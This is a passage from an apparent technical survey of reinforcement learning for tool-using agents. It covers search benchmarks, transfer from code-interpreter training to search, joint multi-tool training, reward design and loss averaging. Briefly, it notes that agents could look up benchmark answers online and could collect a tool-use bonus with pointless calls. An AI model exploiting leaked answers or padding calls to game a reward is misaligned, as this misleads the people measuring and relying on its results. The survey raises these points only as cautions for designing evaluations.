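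*REDSearcher* (2026) also generates attempts asynchronously. A separate server handles all tool calls and switches to a fallback when a search or page request fails. For cheaper experiments, the team built a local simulation of the web. This is a sensible compromise because researchers can test the reward and the training loop on saved pages, then use live search for the final run.

Iris uses live search throughout reinforcement learning. A language model in the training cluster writes a short summary of each page, focused on the query, and also judges the final answers. As in AgentMath, the software can split a long attempt across training steps. After each round of reinforcement learning, the team collects correct attempts at questions that the model solved no more than half the time. It keeps the shortest attempt for each question, provided it includes a minimum number of tool calls, and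 trains the model to imitate these attempts before the next round.

### Search agents in 2026

WebDancer answered 3.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in 2025. In September 2026, the smaller Iris model reached 82.2% and the larger one 88.6%. Better training for search explains only part of this gain, because the starting models had also improved greatly. The Iris report gives results only for the finished agents, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

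Another large part of the score comes from how the software handles long attempts. Search results quickly fill the context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. If this happens before the model has found an answer, the software can delete the history and let the model start the question again. *Iris* lists BrowseComp scores with and without such restarts:

| Agent | Parameters | Without restarts | With restarts |
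| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REDSearcher | 30 billion | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Iris-mini | 35 billion | 64.7% | 82.2% |
| Iris-pro | 397 billion | 72.6% | 88.6% |

Restarts add 17.5 points to Iris-mini's score, more than twice the 7.9-point gap between it and the much larger Iris-pro without restarts, but they also take much more computation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses the same method with up to 1,000 steps per question and describes it as trading more steps for higher accuracy. When an agent's score rises, one therefore has to check whether the model searches better or just gets more tries.

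The Iris team also blocked pages containing the benchmark questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Otherwise an agent could find the answers there, just as coding agents have found known fixes in a project's history.

Iris-pro is close to the leading models in the same comparison, which lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Kimi-K3 at 91.2%. In November 2026, the Bathys agents reached 66.5% with 9 billion parameters and 80.5% with 27 billion. They also check their own answers and sometimes try again, which Iris does not do in its main results, so the scores do not show which training method is better.

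*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, likewise cautions that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable, because the software around the models differs. It evaluates its smaller models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 of the original questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Every model searches the same documents, so differences in search engines and changes to the web cannot affect the result. To measure what training adds, a researcher could run the same model on BrowseComp-Plus before and after training, with the same limit on steps and no restarts.

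## Testing whether skill with code carries over to search

Search-R1 and R1-Searcher show that the training method works for search, but they don't show whether a model trained with a code interpreter searches better than one that wasn't.

Papers that claim their models' tool use "generalizes" may be referring to any of three experiments. In a *new-subject test*, researchers train a model on mathematics with Python, then give it chemistry or business questions, still with Python. In a *new-tool test*, they give the trained model a search engine. In a *retraining test*, they start again from an untrained model and use the same method to train it on search questions. Success in a retraining test shows that the training method also works for search, which is called recipe transfer, but only the new-tool test can show that skill with code helps a model search.

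### What a new-tool test needs

Suppose a model scores 35% on a set of search questions after training with a code interpreter. That score means little without three others for comparison, all obtained with the same search engine, prompt and limit on searches.

The search score of a model trained with code tools can be compared with three others. The first is the score of the untrained model, since many open models can already search to some extent. The second is the score of a model trained on the same mathematics problems in text alone. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason carefully, finish in time and put its answer in the right place, and these skills could help with search questions even if the model never practised with a tool, as happened in Search-R1's experiments. The third is the score of a model trained directly on search, which shows how much there was to gain.

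Call the four scores $U$ (untrained), $T$ (text-only), $C$ (code) and $S$ (search). The share of the possible gain that training with code achieves is

$$\frac{C-U}{S-U}.$$

If $U$ is 30%, $T$ is 33%, $C$ is 35% and $S$ is 50%, training with code gains 5 of the possible 20 points, or a quarter. Text-only training would have gained 3 of those 5, so practice with the interpreter accounts for the other 2, a tenth of the possible gain.

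The model must also be unable to answer the questions from memory. Running every model again without the search engine would show whether it just got better at recalling facts. BrowseComp-Plus suits this purpose. It has 830 questions, so scores near 20% have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and two models need to differ by roughly 4 points for the difference to be convincing.

Counting malformed search calls also helps. An untrained model may choose a suitable query but write it in a form that the software can't read. Training with any tool might fix the formatting, which would be useful but wouldn't improve the queries themselves.

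### ReTool's web search experiment

The conclusion of the 2025 version of ReTool discusses AIME and does not mention web search. For the version published at ICLR 2026, Feng and colleagues added an experiment with the Bing search engine on GAIA and BrowseComp-ZH. They compare ReTool with other systems built on Qwen2.5-32B, including WebDancer, which trains on search, and Search-o1, which gives a model a search engine without further training. They report that ReTool scored highest on both tests, with 46.6% on GAIA and 26.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. The next-best scores were 40.7% and 14.1%.

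Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that their approach generalizes beyond mathematics. They write that they "applied ReTool with the Bing Search tool", but in describing the experiment they do not specify the starting weights or any search questions used for training. They may have given Bing to the model they had trained on mathematics, which would be a new-tool test, or they may have trained Qwen2.5-32B again with Bing in place of the interpreter, which would be a retraining test.

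The second reading seems more likely. If the first were correct, a model never trained to search would have scored nearly twice as high on BrowseComp-ZH as WebDancer, which was trained to search. The paper would probably discuss such a remarkable result in much more than a single paragraph.

Even under the first interpretation, the comparison lacks adequate controls. WebDancer and Search-o1 differ from ReTool in prompts and software as well as training. GAIA also includes tasks that need calculation, so a model that kept its interpreter could score higher on GAIA without searching better. A clear test would give both the mathematics-trained model and the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct access to Bing, with identical prompts.

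Other experiments also support recipe transfer. Ye and colleagues, for example, use their in-context method to train separate models for search and mathematics. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) uses the same training code for three kinds of work, each with different tools and grading. In bug fixing, the agent has only a command line, and hidden tests determine the reward. In web research, it gathers evidence from many pages and cross-checks it. In the remaining tasks, it changes records in an application, and the software checks the final state of the database.

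### The same interpreter on new subjects

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone, with a Python interpreter. Their method, TGRL, adds a reward for correctly formatted tool calls to the usual reward for correct answers. They then tested the models with the same interpreter on GPQA, on TheoremQA, which asks for applications of theorems, and on WebInstruct, which covers many school and university subjects:

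| Model | Interpreter | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 38.7% |
| ToRL-7B | yes | 35.8% | 48.6% | 68.2% | 50.9% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | yes | 36.2% | 49.5% | 70.7% | 52.1% |
| TGRL-7B | yes | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% | 53.2% |

TGRL beats the untrained model by 14.5 points when both have the interpreter, but the interpreter lowers the untrained model's score by 6 points. TGRL's gain over the untrained model working in text is therefore 8.5 points. This gain is smallest on GPQA, which probably depends most on specialist knowledge.

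The table has no model trained on the same problems in text alone, so some or all of the 8.5 points could come from better general reasoning. The group's breakdown of WebInstruct by subject supports this possibility, since TGRL scored 80.8% in philosophy, almost as high as its 82.3% in physics. A Python program can rarely settle a philosophical question, so the model must have answered most of the philosophy questions without much help from the interpreter.

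Good formatting seems to matter too. Without the format reward, the 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over plain text on subjects other than mathematics, scoring 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the untrained model without a tool. It kept most of its improvement in mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 50.5% to 37.5%, still far above the untrained model's 3.2%.

The absolute scores also warrant caution, because Chen and colleagues list ReTool at 42.3% on GPQA, whereas Feng and colleagues report 58.7%. The two groups may have used different question subsets or settings. The 16.4-point gap is more than twice TGRL's 7.8-point gain on GPQA with the 32-billion-parameter model.

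These results make it plausible that a model can also use its interpreter on chemistry or physics problems. In one example, the model calculates the pressures in a gas mixture at equilibrium much as it would solve a competition problem. It sets up an equation and does the calculation in Python, which gives it no practice in searching.

### From mathematics to a search engine

In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using tools that run as Python code in a sandbox. They then gave the models a search tool that was not part of the training and tested them on three sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

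The reward gives the model credit for a correct answer, for making no failed tool calls, and for using the same set of tools that a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B, used on that problem. For example, if the teacher used an equation solver and a plotting function, the model has to use those two and no others, but the order and number of calls don't matter.

Choi and colleagues designed this reward because simpler ones had led to poor tool use. When they rewarded only correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter student increasingly avoided tools. When they rewarded it for matching the teacher's calls in sequence, it used the tools but made more and more invalid calls.

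They report that their reward led to better results with unfamiliar tools than imitating the teacher's solutions or matching its calls in sequence, and that it narrowed the gap between the students and the teacher. This is direct evidence that skill with code tools transfers to search. The comparison also includes the untrained models, which meets one of the conditions above.

It does not include a model trained in text alone. The run that rewarded only correct answers comes fairly close, because the model drifted away from tools, but it still had them and sometimes used them. There is also no model trained on search, so one can't tell what share of the possible gain the mathematics training achieved.

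The reward for making no failed calls also suggests a more modest explanation for gains in search. Small models often write calls that don't run. If mathematics training fixes this, search scores will rise even if the queries are no better. Comparing accuracy only on attempts where every search call was valid would help to separate this effect from better queries.

The models in this test were also not very good with code. After training, the Qwen2.5-7B student solved 12.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while ZeroTIR reached 50.0% with a base model of the same size. The comparison is rough because the starting models and tools differ, but the experiment clearly did not test how well skill carries over to search after training as successful as ZeroTIR's. It might carry over better because the model has learned more, or worse because the model has become more specialized.

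### From software repair to BrowseComp-Plus

In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill with programming carries over to search. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 bug-fixing tasks from R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE also used. The resulting model, SA-SWE-32B, solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4% before training. They also tested it on tasks it had not trained for, including BrowseComp-Plus and WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites. They conclude that the model "generalizes effectively" to these tasks.

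BrowseComp-Plus is harder than HotpotQA because one of its questions may take dozens of searches. A gain on it would matter more to anyone building a research agent.

But fixing a bug in a repository already involves a lot of searching. The agent starts from a vague description, looks for the relevant function among hundreds of files, follows references between files and drops leads that turn out to be irrelevant. Cao and colleagues trained their agent with a tool that searches the parsed structure of the code. If SA-SWE-32B is better at finding documents, it may have learned this from finding functions. A model trained on AIME problems gets no such practice, so the result may not hold for ReTool or ToRL.

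The gain may also come from searching for longer. Software tasks reward an agent that keeps working for many turns, while an untrained model may stop after a few searches on a BrowseComp question. An agent that searches for longer will find more answers even if its queries are no better. Comparing the two models after the same number of searches would show how much of the gain comes from the extra searches.

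A training run without the code-search tool would be a useful control. If the resulting model improved just as much on BrowseComp-Plus, practice in searching code could not be the main reason for the gains.

Cao and colleagues also used their software to train a separate research agent. This retraining test adds to the evidence for recipe transfer.

### How much training elsewhere helps search

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, provide the missing scale, although none of their training used mathematics or a code interpreter. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested each model in all five. These are the scores on SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine:

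| Training environment | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| WebShop (finding products in an online shop) | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 23.5% | 29.6% |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 22.6% | 29.4% |
| SearchQA | 41.8% | 46.1% |

Training on the other four environments lowered the SearchQA score by about 0.1 points on average at both model sizes. WebShop helped most, raising the larger model's score by 2.1 points, which is 14% of the 14.9 points gained by training on search itself. WebShop is also the environment most like SearchQA, because the agent has to type queries into the shop's search box.

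Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. To find out why, Xi and colleagues looked at individual attempts. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and then struggled to find the relevant details on the page, while the search-trained model picked out the key terms and found the right product. So transfer can be substantial when two environments call for the same skill, but it can be much stronger in one direction than the other.

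Training on other tasks carried over poorly to search, partly because it did not teach the models to revise their queries. In one SearchQA example, the search-trained agent failed at first, then made its queries more specific and recovered. An agent trained on household tasks sent nearly the same query repeatedly, got the same results and never found the answer. Xi and colleagues also blame the search environment's sparse feedback, which gives an agent little guidance after a mistake.

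An agent can also learn to rely on help that its training environment provides. After training in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step, the larger model's WebShop score dropped from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. A model trained with an interpreter might similarly rely on error messages, which a search engine doesn't give for a bad query.

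### When training in one environment makes a model worse in others

Most of Xi and colleagues' models improved slightly outside their training environment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta. They trained it in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Outside the training environment, 16 of 18 scores fell. For instance, Sokoban training cut one model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%.

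Part of this is forgetting. That model had reached 34.4% only because the Meta team had first trained it for 20 steps in WebShop. The other starting model had imitated examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, and it lost less in those environments but more in Sokoban, which the examples did not cover. Further training on mathematics may therefore weaken a model's search skills, so its search should be tested again afterwards.

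Liu and colleagues then asked which training environments do the least damage to other abilities. Realism did not seem to matter, since the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved those abilities better than the realistic household tasks. The environments that did less damage had long descriptions at each step and needed long sequences of actions. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit equally well, so the team tested the effect of longer descriptions directly. They added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to what the model read in half of its training attempts.

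This raised the combined score in the other environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. The paper lists gains of up to 42.5%, but its own scores and formula give at most 33%. Learning to ignore distractions seems useful almost anywhere.

By this account, training on mathematics with an interpreter prepares a model poorly for search, because a ToRL program often prints a single number, with no irrelevant text for the model to ignore. A trainer could easily test this by padding the interpreter's output with irrelevant text during training and checking whether search scores improve.

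The models in ReTool and ToRL reason in writing before they act, which also helped in Meta's experiments. After ALFWorld training with written reasoning, the model that had started from imitation scored 30.5% in WebShop. When it trained and acted without written reasoning, it scored 1.0%, although it still did well on ALFWorld's household tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a further reason for doubt. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not raise its scores on three tests of general tool use above those of its supervised starting point. Training on synthetic tasks in more than 1,800 generated environments with their own tools did raise them. The narrower training already included search, so this comparison does not measure transfer from code to search, but it shows that heavy training with two tools need not make a model better with others.

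The only comparable result for mathematics is that rStar2-Agent declined slightly on the Berkeley function-calling test. This fits Meta's findings better than MENTOR's optimistic results, though calling functions correctly is only a small part of searching.

### Two company reports

Amazon and Surge AI have both reported broader benefits from training agents. Amazon develops web agents and Surge makes training environments, so both gain if customers believe such training transfers.

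Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* describes a model that solved mathematics problems well in plain text but poorly when the same problems appeared on a web page and it had to type its answers into a box. After Amazon trained the model on a few thousand web-page problems, the gap shrank. The model also improved on web-page versions of MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as history and law.

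The report gives no figures for these gains. More importantly, the training and test tasks use the same kind of page, with a question to read and a box to fill in. Only the subject is new, so learning to handle the page could explain much of the improvement. Amazon also says that training on mathematics, code and charts before web tasks produced more careful agents. For example, they checked for pop-up windows and confirmed that they had found the right section before answering. But these agents also trained on web tasks, so the result supports that order of training without showing that the earlier skills were enough on their own.

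Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, on office tasks that combine spreadsheets, calendars, a terminal, search and other tools. The model's score rose by 17.3 points on held-out tasks of the same kind, 9.6 on Toolathlon (a public benchmark of long tasks with many tools), 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on the Berkeley function-calling test. The gain was largest on the tasks most like the training tasks, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the four numbers are only loosely comparable.

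The training tools included search, and the training collection shares its name with Toolathlon. The results support training on a wide range of tools, but they can't show whether skill with code alone would have been enough.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Training with an interpreter teaches a model to pause its reasoning to make a call, use the result in the next step and stop when it has an answer. Search also requires these skills. Habits like these most easily explain MENTOR's improvement with an unfamiliar search tool, and they could add several points to the score of a small model that starts out writing broken calls.

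More general habits can also carry over, at least when training rewards them directly. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a maze game where the letters A to D stand for the four directions in an unknown order. The model plays several rounds in the same maze world and writes itself a note between rounds. Training raised its success rate from 18% to 45% in the first round, and from 28% to 76% in the fourth, because by then it had worked out which direction each letter stood for. The team found signs that the habit of learning from earlier attempts also helps in other environments. A search agent needs a similar habit when its first queries fail. ToRL gives a model little chance to develop it, because by default it allows only one program per problem.

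The argument against transfer is that search requires skills that working with an interpreter does not exercise, such as choosing words that a relevant page is likely to contain and deciding between sources that disagree. The agent that looked up George III's death had the wrong king, and practice with Python would not have helped it notice.

Some habits learned in mathematics could hurt search. Models' tendency to trust their own reasoning over a tool's output is riskier when the answer is an obscure fact. In Xi and colleagues' search experiments, guessing and making up facts accounted for 23.8% of failures among search-trained agents and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere, so direct training on search had not eliminated the problem.

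Training with code tools seems likely to improve search slightly in models that handle tool calls badly, and little or not at all in those that already handle them well. Training on code repositories may help more than training on mathematics, because it includes a kind of search. None of the transfer results comes close to justifying replacing search training with training on mathematics with code. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, direct training gained about seven times as much as the best alternative.

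Most of the models needed for a much better estimate already exist. ZeroTIR trains Qwen2.5-7B with a code interpreter, and Search-R1 trains it with a search engine. A team could test both trained models and the original Qwen2.5-7B on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search tool. It would only have to train one more model, on ZeroTIR's problems using text alone. If BrowseComp-Plus proved too hard for models of this size, the team could use Search-R1's multi-hop question sets instead.

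## Training with several tools and tasks together

Practice with code seems to help search only a little, so a trainer who wants a model to do both can train it on both. Joint training also prepares a model for questions that need two tools. For example, to count the days between the deaths of George IV and William IV, a model has to look up the dates, 26 June 1830 and 20 June 1837, and then run a short program, which gives 2,551. ToRL trains a model to use only code and Search-R1 trains one to use only search, so neither model can do both steps.

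### One format for every tool

*Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) each trained one model to use both code and search. Each system uses different tags for search calls and code calls but puts the output of both tools between the same result tags.

*VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a general framework built on this idea. Each tool is a small Python file that defines how to recognize and run a call and what information to keep during an attempt, so adding a tool requires no change to the training code. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar standard interface between models and training environments.

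If the software joins the tool's output to the model's text before converting them to tokens, the Qwen2.5 tokenizer may merge the last bracket of a code tag with the line break after it. Training would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never wrote. Jiang and colleagues avoid this error by converting the two parts separately.

Their framework runs each attempt independently, as AgentMath does. This cut generation time from 87 to 66 seconds for mathematics and from 193 to 98 seconds for web search. It should help even more in a mixed batch, where short mathematics attempts would otherwise wait for long searches.

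However, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their six tasks, so their results show that one framework can serve many tools, but not that one model can learn to use them all. They also report that their search model beat Search-R1 by 10.9 points, but this is true only of the version trained with GRPO. The PPO version scored 43.1%, 2.8 points below their model.

### Comparing joint models with specialists

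The Tool-Star and AutoTIR teams both compared their models with ToRL and Search-R1, using versions of the same size:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, untrained | 3 billion | 10.0 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| ToRL | 3 billion | 20.0 | 72.0 | 37.9 | 25.4 |
| Search-R1 | 3 billion | 0.0 | 26.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| Tool-Star | 3 billion | 20.0 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
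| Qwen2.5-Instruct, untrained | 7 billion | 0.0 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| ToRL | 7 billion | 33.3 | 58.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Search-R1 | 7 billion | 13.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| AutoTIR | 7 billion | 33.3 | 62.6 | 43.2 | 43.2 |

Each joint model equals or beats both specialists on all four tests. But the specialists learned from different data by different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on both tools.

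The two halves of the table also use different scoring. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be much worse at MATH500 than the 3-billion-parameter one, as the scores suggest. AutoTIR required an exact match, which probably rejected many correct answers in the wrong format, while Tool-Star used a language model to judge mathematics answers. As a result, search training appears to harm mathematics in the upper half (from 63.0 to 26.0) and improve it in the lower half (from 20.4 to 36.0).

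ToRL's HotpotQA scores differ for another reason. ToRL has no search engine, but Dong and colleagues gave it five retrieved documents per question, which explains its score of 37.9. Its score of 1.1 in the other comparison suggests that it had to answer from memory there.

A fair test would train a joint model and two specialists on the same problems. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to such a test on AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. It found no statistically significant differences between the joint model, the specialists and models made by merging the specialists' weights. The benchmark is small, so joint training could still help or hurt modestly.

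*MintAct* (2026), which trains visual agents to operate phones and computers, found that joint reinforcement learning beat specialist models on average. Training on mobile and desktop tasks also raised scores on two web benchmarks, from 57.5 to 60.8 and from 30.0 to 32.8, although this stage included no web data. Visual tool use, which is less similar to the training tasks and was also left out, did not improve. In the text-only experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on mathematics and code together kept nearly all the gain in each subject.

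Joint training therefore seems unlikely to do much harm when the tasks are few and the mix is sensible. But none of these experiments compares joint and separate training for a code interpreter and a search engine, so it is still unclear whether learning to use one helps a model use the other.

### Choosing the right tool, or none

Dong and colleagues begin teaching this choice during the cold start. They have a model attempt each question with and without tools. They use the text-only solution as a demonstration if it succeeds, and the solution with tool calls if the model succeeds only with tools. They use the questions it fails both ways for reinforcement learning.

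During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the attempt used both search and code. A wrong answer earns 0, and a badly formatted attempt earns −1. The bonus suits the question about the two kings, but a model could also collect it by adding a pointless search to an arithmetic problem. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO would strongly reinforce the pointless searches, however small the bonus. Hard questions make such groups less common.

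AutoTIR uses nearly the opposite rule. Its reward is

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{act}}+0.9\,r_{\text{out}},$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ measures the answer. For mathematics and knowledge questions, $r_{\text{act}}$ is 1 for calling the right tool and −1 for calling the wrong one. The right tool is the interpreter for mathematics and the search engine for knowledge questions. A correct answer with the right tool earns 1.0. If the model also calls the wrong tool, it earns 0.8, still far more than the 0.19 for a well-formatted wrong answer with the right tool.

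If the question about the kings were classified as a knowledge question, AutoTIR would penalize the program that counts the days, while Tool-Star would reward it. AutoTIR's rule works when every training problem needs only one kind of tool. Training a model to combine tools requires questions that need both, and any bonus should apply only to those questions.

Without the penalty for using the wrong tool, AutoTIR's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 58.2% on MATH500 and from 44.5% to 42.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but hardly changed on HotpotQA. The penalty therefore seems useful, though the choice of training data seems to matter more.

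To teach the model when no tool is needed, Wei and colleagues include factual questions that the starting model can already answer from memory. They also include ordinary instructions, with no reward or penalty for the choice of tool. Leaving out these instructions cut the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 51.0% to 13.1%. Scores on the mathematics and search tests in the same experiment fell by about three points at most, so those tests alone would not have shown the damage. Even with the full mixture, training lowered the IFEval score from 67.7% to 51.0%.

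The trainer should also count calls to each tool separately. In the VerlTool experiments, database calls fell quickly because the model learned to predict the results of simple queries, while web search calls rose. In a joint run, the total number of calls could stay steady even if both changes occurred.

### Giving long and short attempts a fair weight

Jiang and colleagues found that mathematics problems typically take one to four tool calls, while software tasks can take more than 100. When a batch contains both, the way the training software averages the objective determines how much each task counts.

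Suppose a batch has equal numbers of mathematics and search attempts. In each mathematics attempt, the model writes 2,000 tokens and the interpreter returns 500. In each search attempt, the model writes 8,000 tokens and the search engine returns 24,000. Loss masking removes the returned text, but the software can average over the remaining tokens in several ways:

| Method of averaging | Weight of mathematics | Weight of search |
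| --- | --- | --- |
| Over all model-written tokens in the batch | 20% | 80% |
| Within each attempt, over its model-written tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Within each attempt, but dividing by its full length | 76% | 24% |

With the first method, every token counts equally, so search gets 8,000/10,000 of the weight. VerlTool uses the second:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t},$$

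where $N$ is the number of attempts, $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is the mask and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token. Every attempt now counts equally, but a token in a search attempt counts only a quarter as much as one in a mathematics attempt.

The third method, an easy mistake to make, masks the returned text but still counts it in the length. A mathematics attempt then gets a weight of 2,000/2,500 = 0.8 and a search attempt only 8,000/32,000 = 0.25, so longer pages from the search engine reduce the weight of search attempts.

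The trainer can also change the mix of problems. Four mathematics attempts for every search attempt would give the two tasks equal weight under the first method, while equal numbers of attempts are enough under the second.

Unequal difficulty can upset the balance again. Suppose the model solves 25% of its attempts at each mathematics problem and 2% at each search question. With 16 attempts per problem, about 99% of the mathematics groups but only 28% of the search groups contain both successes and failures. The other groups have zero advantages. Even with equal weight per attempt, search then supplies only about 22% of the attempts the model can learn from.

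*AgentRL* (2025) addresses part of this problem by rescaling the advantages within each task:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{A_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the token advantages for task $i$ in the batch. In the example, if the groups with zero advantages stay in the batch and attempts within a task are equally long, the remaining search advantages grow by a factor of about 1.9. When the AgentRL team left out this step, scores dropped clearly and the model learned the tasks at different rates.

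*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rescaling ignores differences in the model's progress across tasks, which can mean that one task needs much more exploration than another. *ASTOR* (2026) found that sampling more often from the tasks with the largest gradients had no consistent advantage over sampling equally from its four programming tasks, because a large gradient does not reliably mean that the model will learn more.

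Long searches can also delay a mixed training run. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses the same training objective for code, general tool use and search, but a separate reward for each. The system saves unfinished searches and resumes them in later steps, much as AgentMath does with long mathematics attempts.

### Why more tasks can bring smaller gains

*R1-Code-Interpreter* shows that simply mixing many tasks can greatly reduce the gains from reinforcement learning, even with only one tool. Its 144 tasks include logic puzzles, planning and spatial reasoning, with 107 for training and 37 for testing. With 50 problems per task, reinforcement learning improved the average score by up to 27.4 points when the model trained on one task, but by only 3.3 points when it trained on all 107.

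The paper attributes the poor result to the variety of the tasks and a shortage of useful problems, since the model almost never solved many of those available. Another possible reason is that each task gets fewer updates in a larger mixture unless the run is much longer.

The solution was to begin with the problems that had the most to teach. The model, after imitation training, made 20 attempts at each problem. If a fraction $p$ of them were correct, the problem's improvement potential was

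$$\Pi=4p(1-p).$$

A problem with 10 correct attempts has the maximum potential of 1, while problems with 2 or 18 correct attempts both have a potential of 0.36. Staging by difficulty would put the latter two in different stages, although both give GRPO few useful comparisons.

Training started with the quarter of the problems whose potential was at least 0.64, which means 4 to 16 correct attempts out of 20. ZeroTIR's filter keeps the same range. After every 150 steps, the software added the next quarter and kept the earlier ones. These are the average scores on the 37 test tasks:

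| Training of Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, with interpreter | 20.1% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Imitation | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the full mixture | 51.5% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Imitation, then stages by difficulty | 53.4% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Imitation, then stages by potential | 58.0% | 66.6% | 72.4% |

Staging by potential raised the average gain from reinforcement learning on these tasks from 3.5 to 10.6 points. The paper's headline figures, 3.4 and 9.3, also include the training tasks. Imitation still contributed more than reinforcement learning at every size.

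The team's measure of potential may also have favoured problems that help the model learn to choose a method. The 20 attempts came from four strategies, including one that used only text and one that had to answer with code. A problem that code always solves and text never does will tend to have high potential, and the model can learn a lot from trying both.

In these experiments, training on one group of problems at a time and dropping the earlier ones worked worse than adding each group to the previous ones. Training in strict sequence also risks forgetting. For example, training on the Sokoban puzzle lowered a Llama model's score in the WebShop environment. Remeasuring the potential before each stage sped up learning but brought no lasting benefit, and a second full round of training did not improve the test score.

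### Turning programming problems into tool environments

A trainer can use thousands of different tools instead of training on a few and hoping for transfer. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) create these tools from programming problems. The model solves each problem by calling small tools instead of writing a program.

In one example, the model must find the number closest to 8 in a hidden sorted list. The first tool returns the target and the length of the list, the second returns the number at a chosen position, and the third submits an answer. In the printed attempt, the model looks up 9, 2 and 5 and correctly submits 9.

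To check that an environment can be solved, a language model writes up to ten programs that use only the environment's tools, and at least one must pass all the tests. The team also requires at least four tools and between 10 and 256 calls per task, so the example above is too simple for the final collection. They discard tasks that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks, which take 44 steps on average.

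Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these tasks raised its score from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and from 66.8% to 80.8% on 50 ALFWorld household tasks. Its average over six tests rose from 42.3% to 49.6%. Without the filters for difficulty and number of calls, the average was 46.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.8 points on average, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B became slightly worse at logic puzzles.

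These results come from tests with unfamiliar tools and are more encouraging than most of the evidence on transfer from a single environment, but none of the tests involves searching for documents. Du and colleagues overstate the weakness of imitation. Imitating the verified solution programs lowered the six-test average to 41.3%, but imitating successful attempts by a stronger model raised it to 47.9%, achieving about three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. The wide range of environments may therefore matter more than the training algorithm.

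### Generating environments from real services

Some systems use a language model to simulate the environment, but *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such simulations are expensive and may return made-up results. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University and ByteDance, instead generates environments with working tools and stored data. It starts from descriptions of real services and product requirements. One agent collects related data from the web, and another writes tools to read and change it. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

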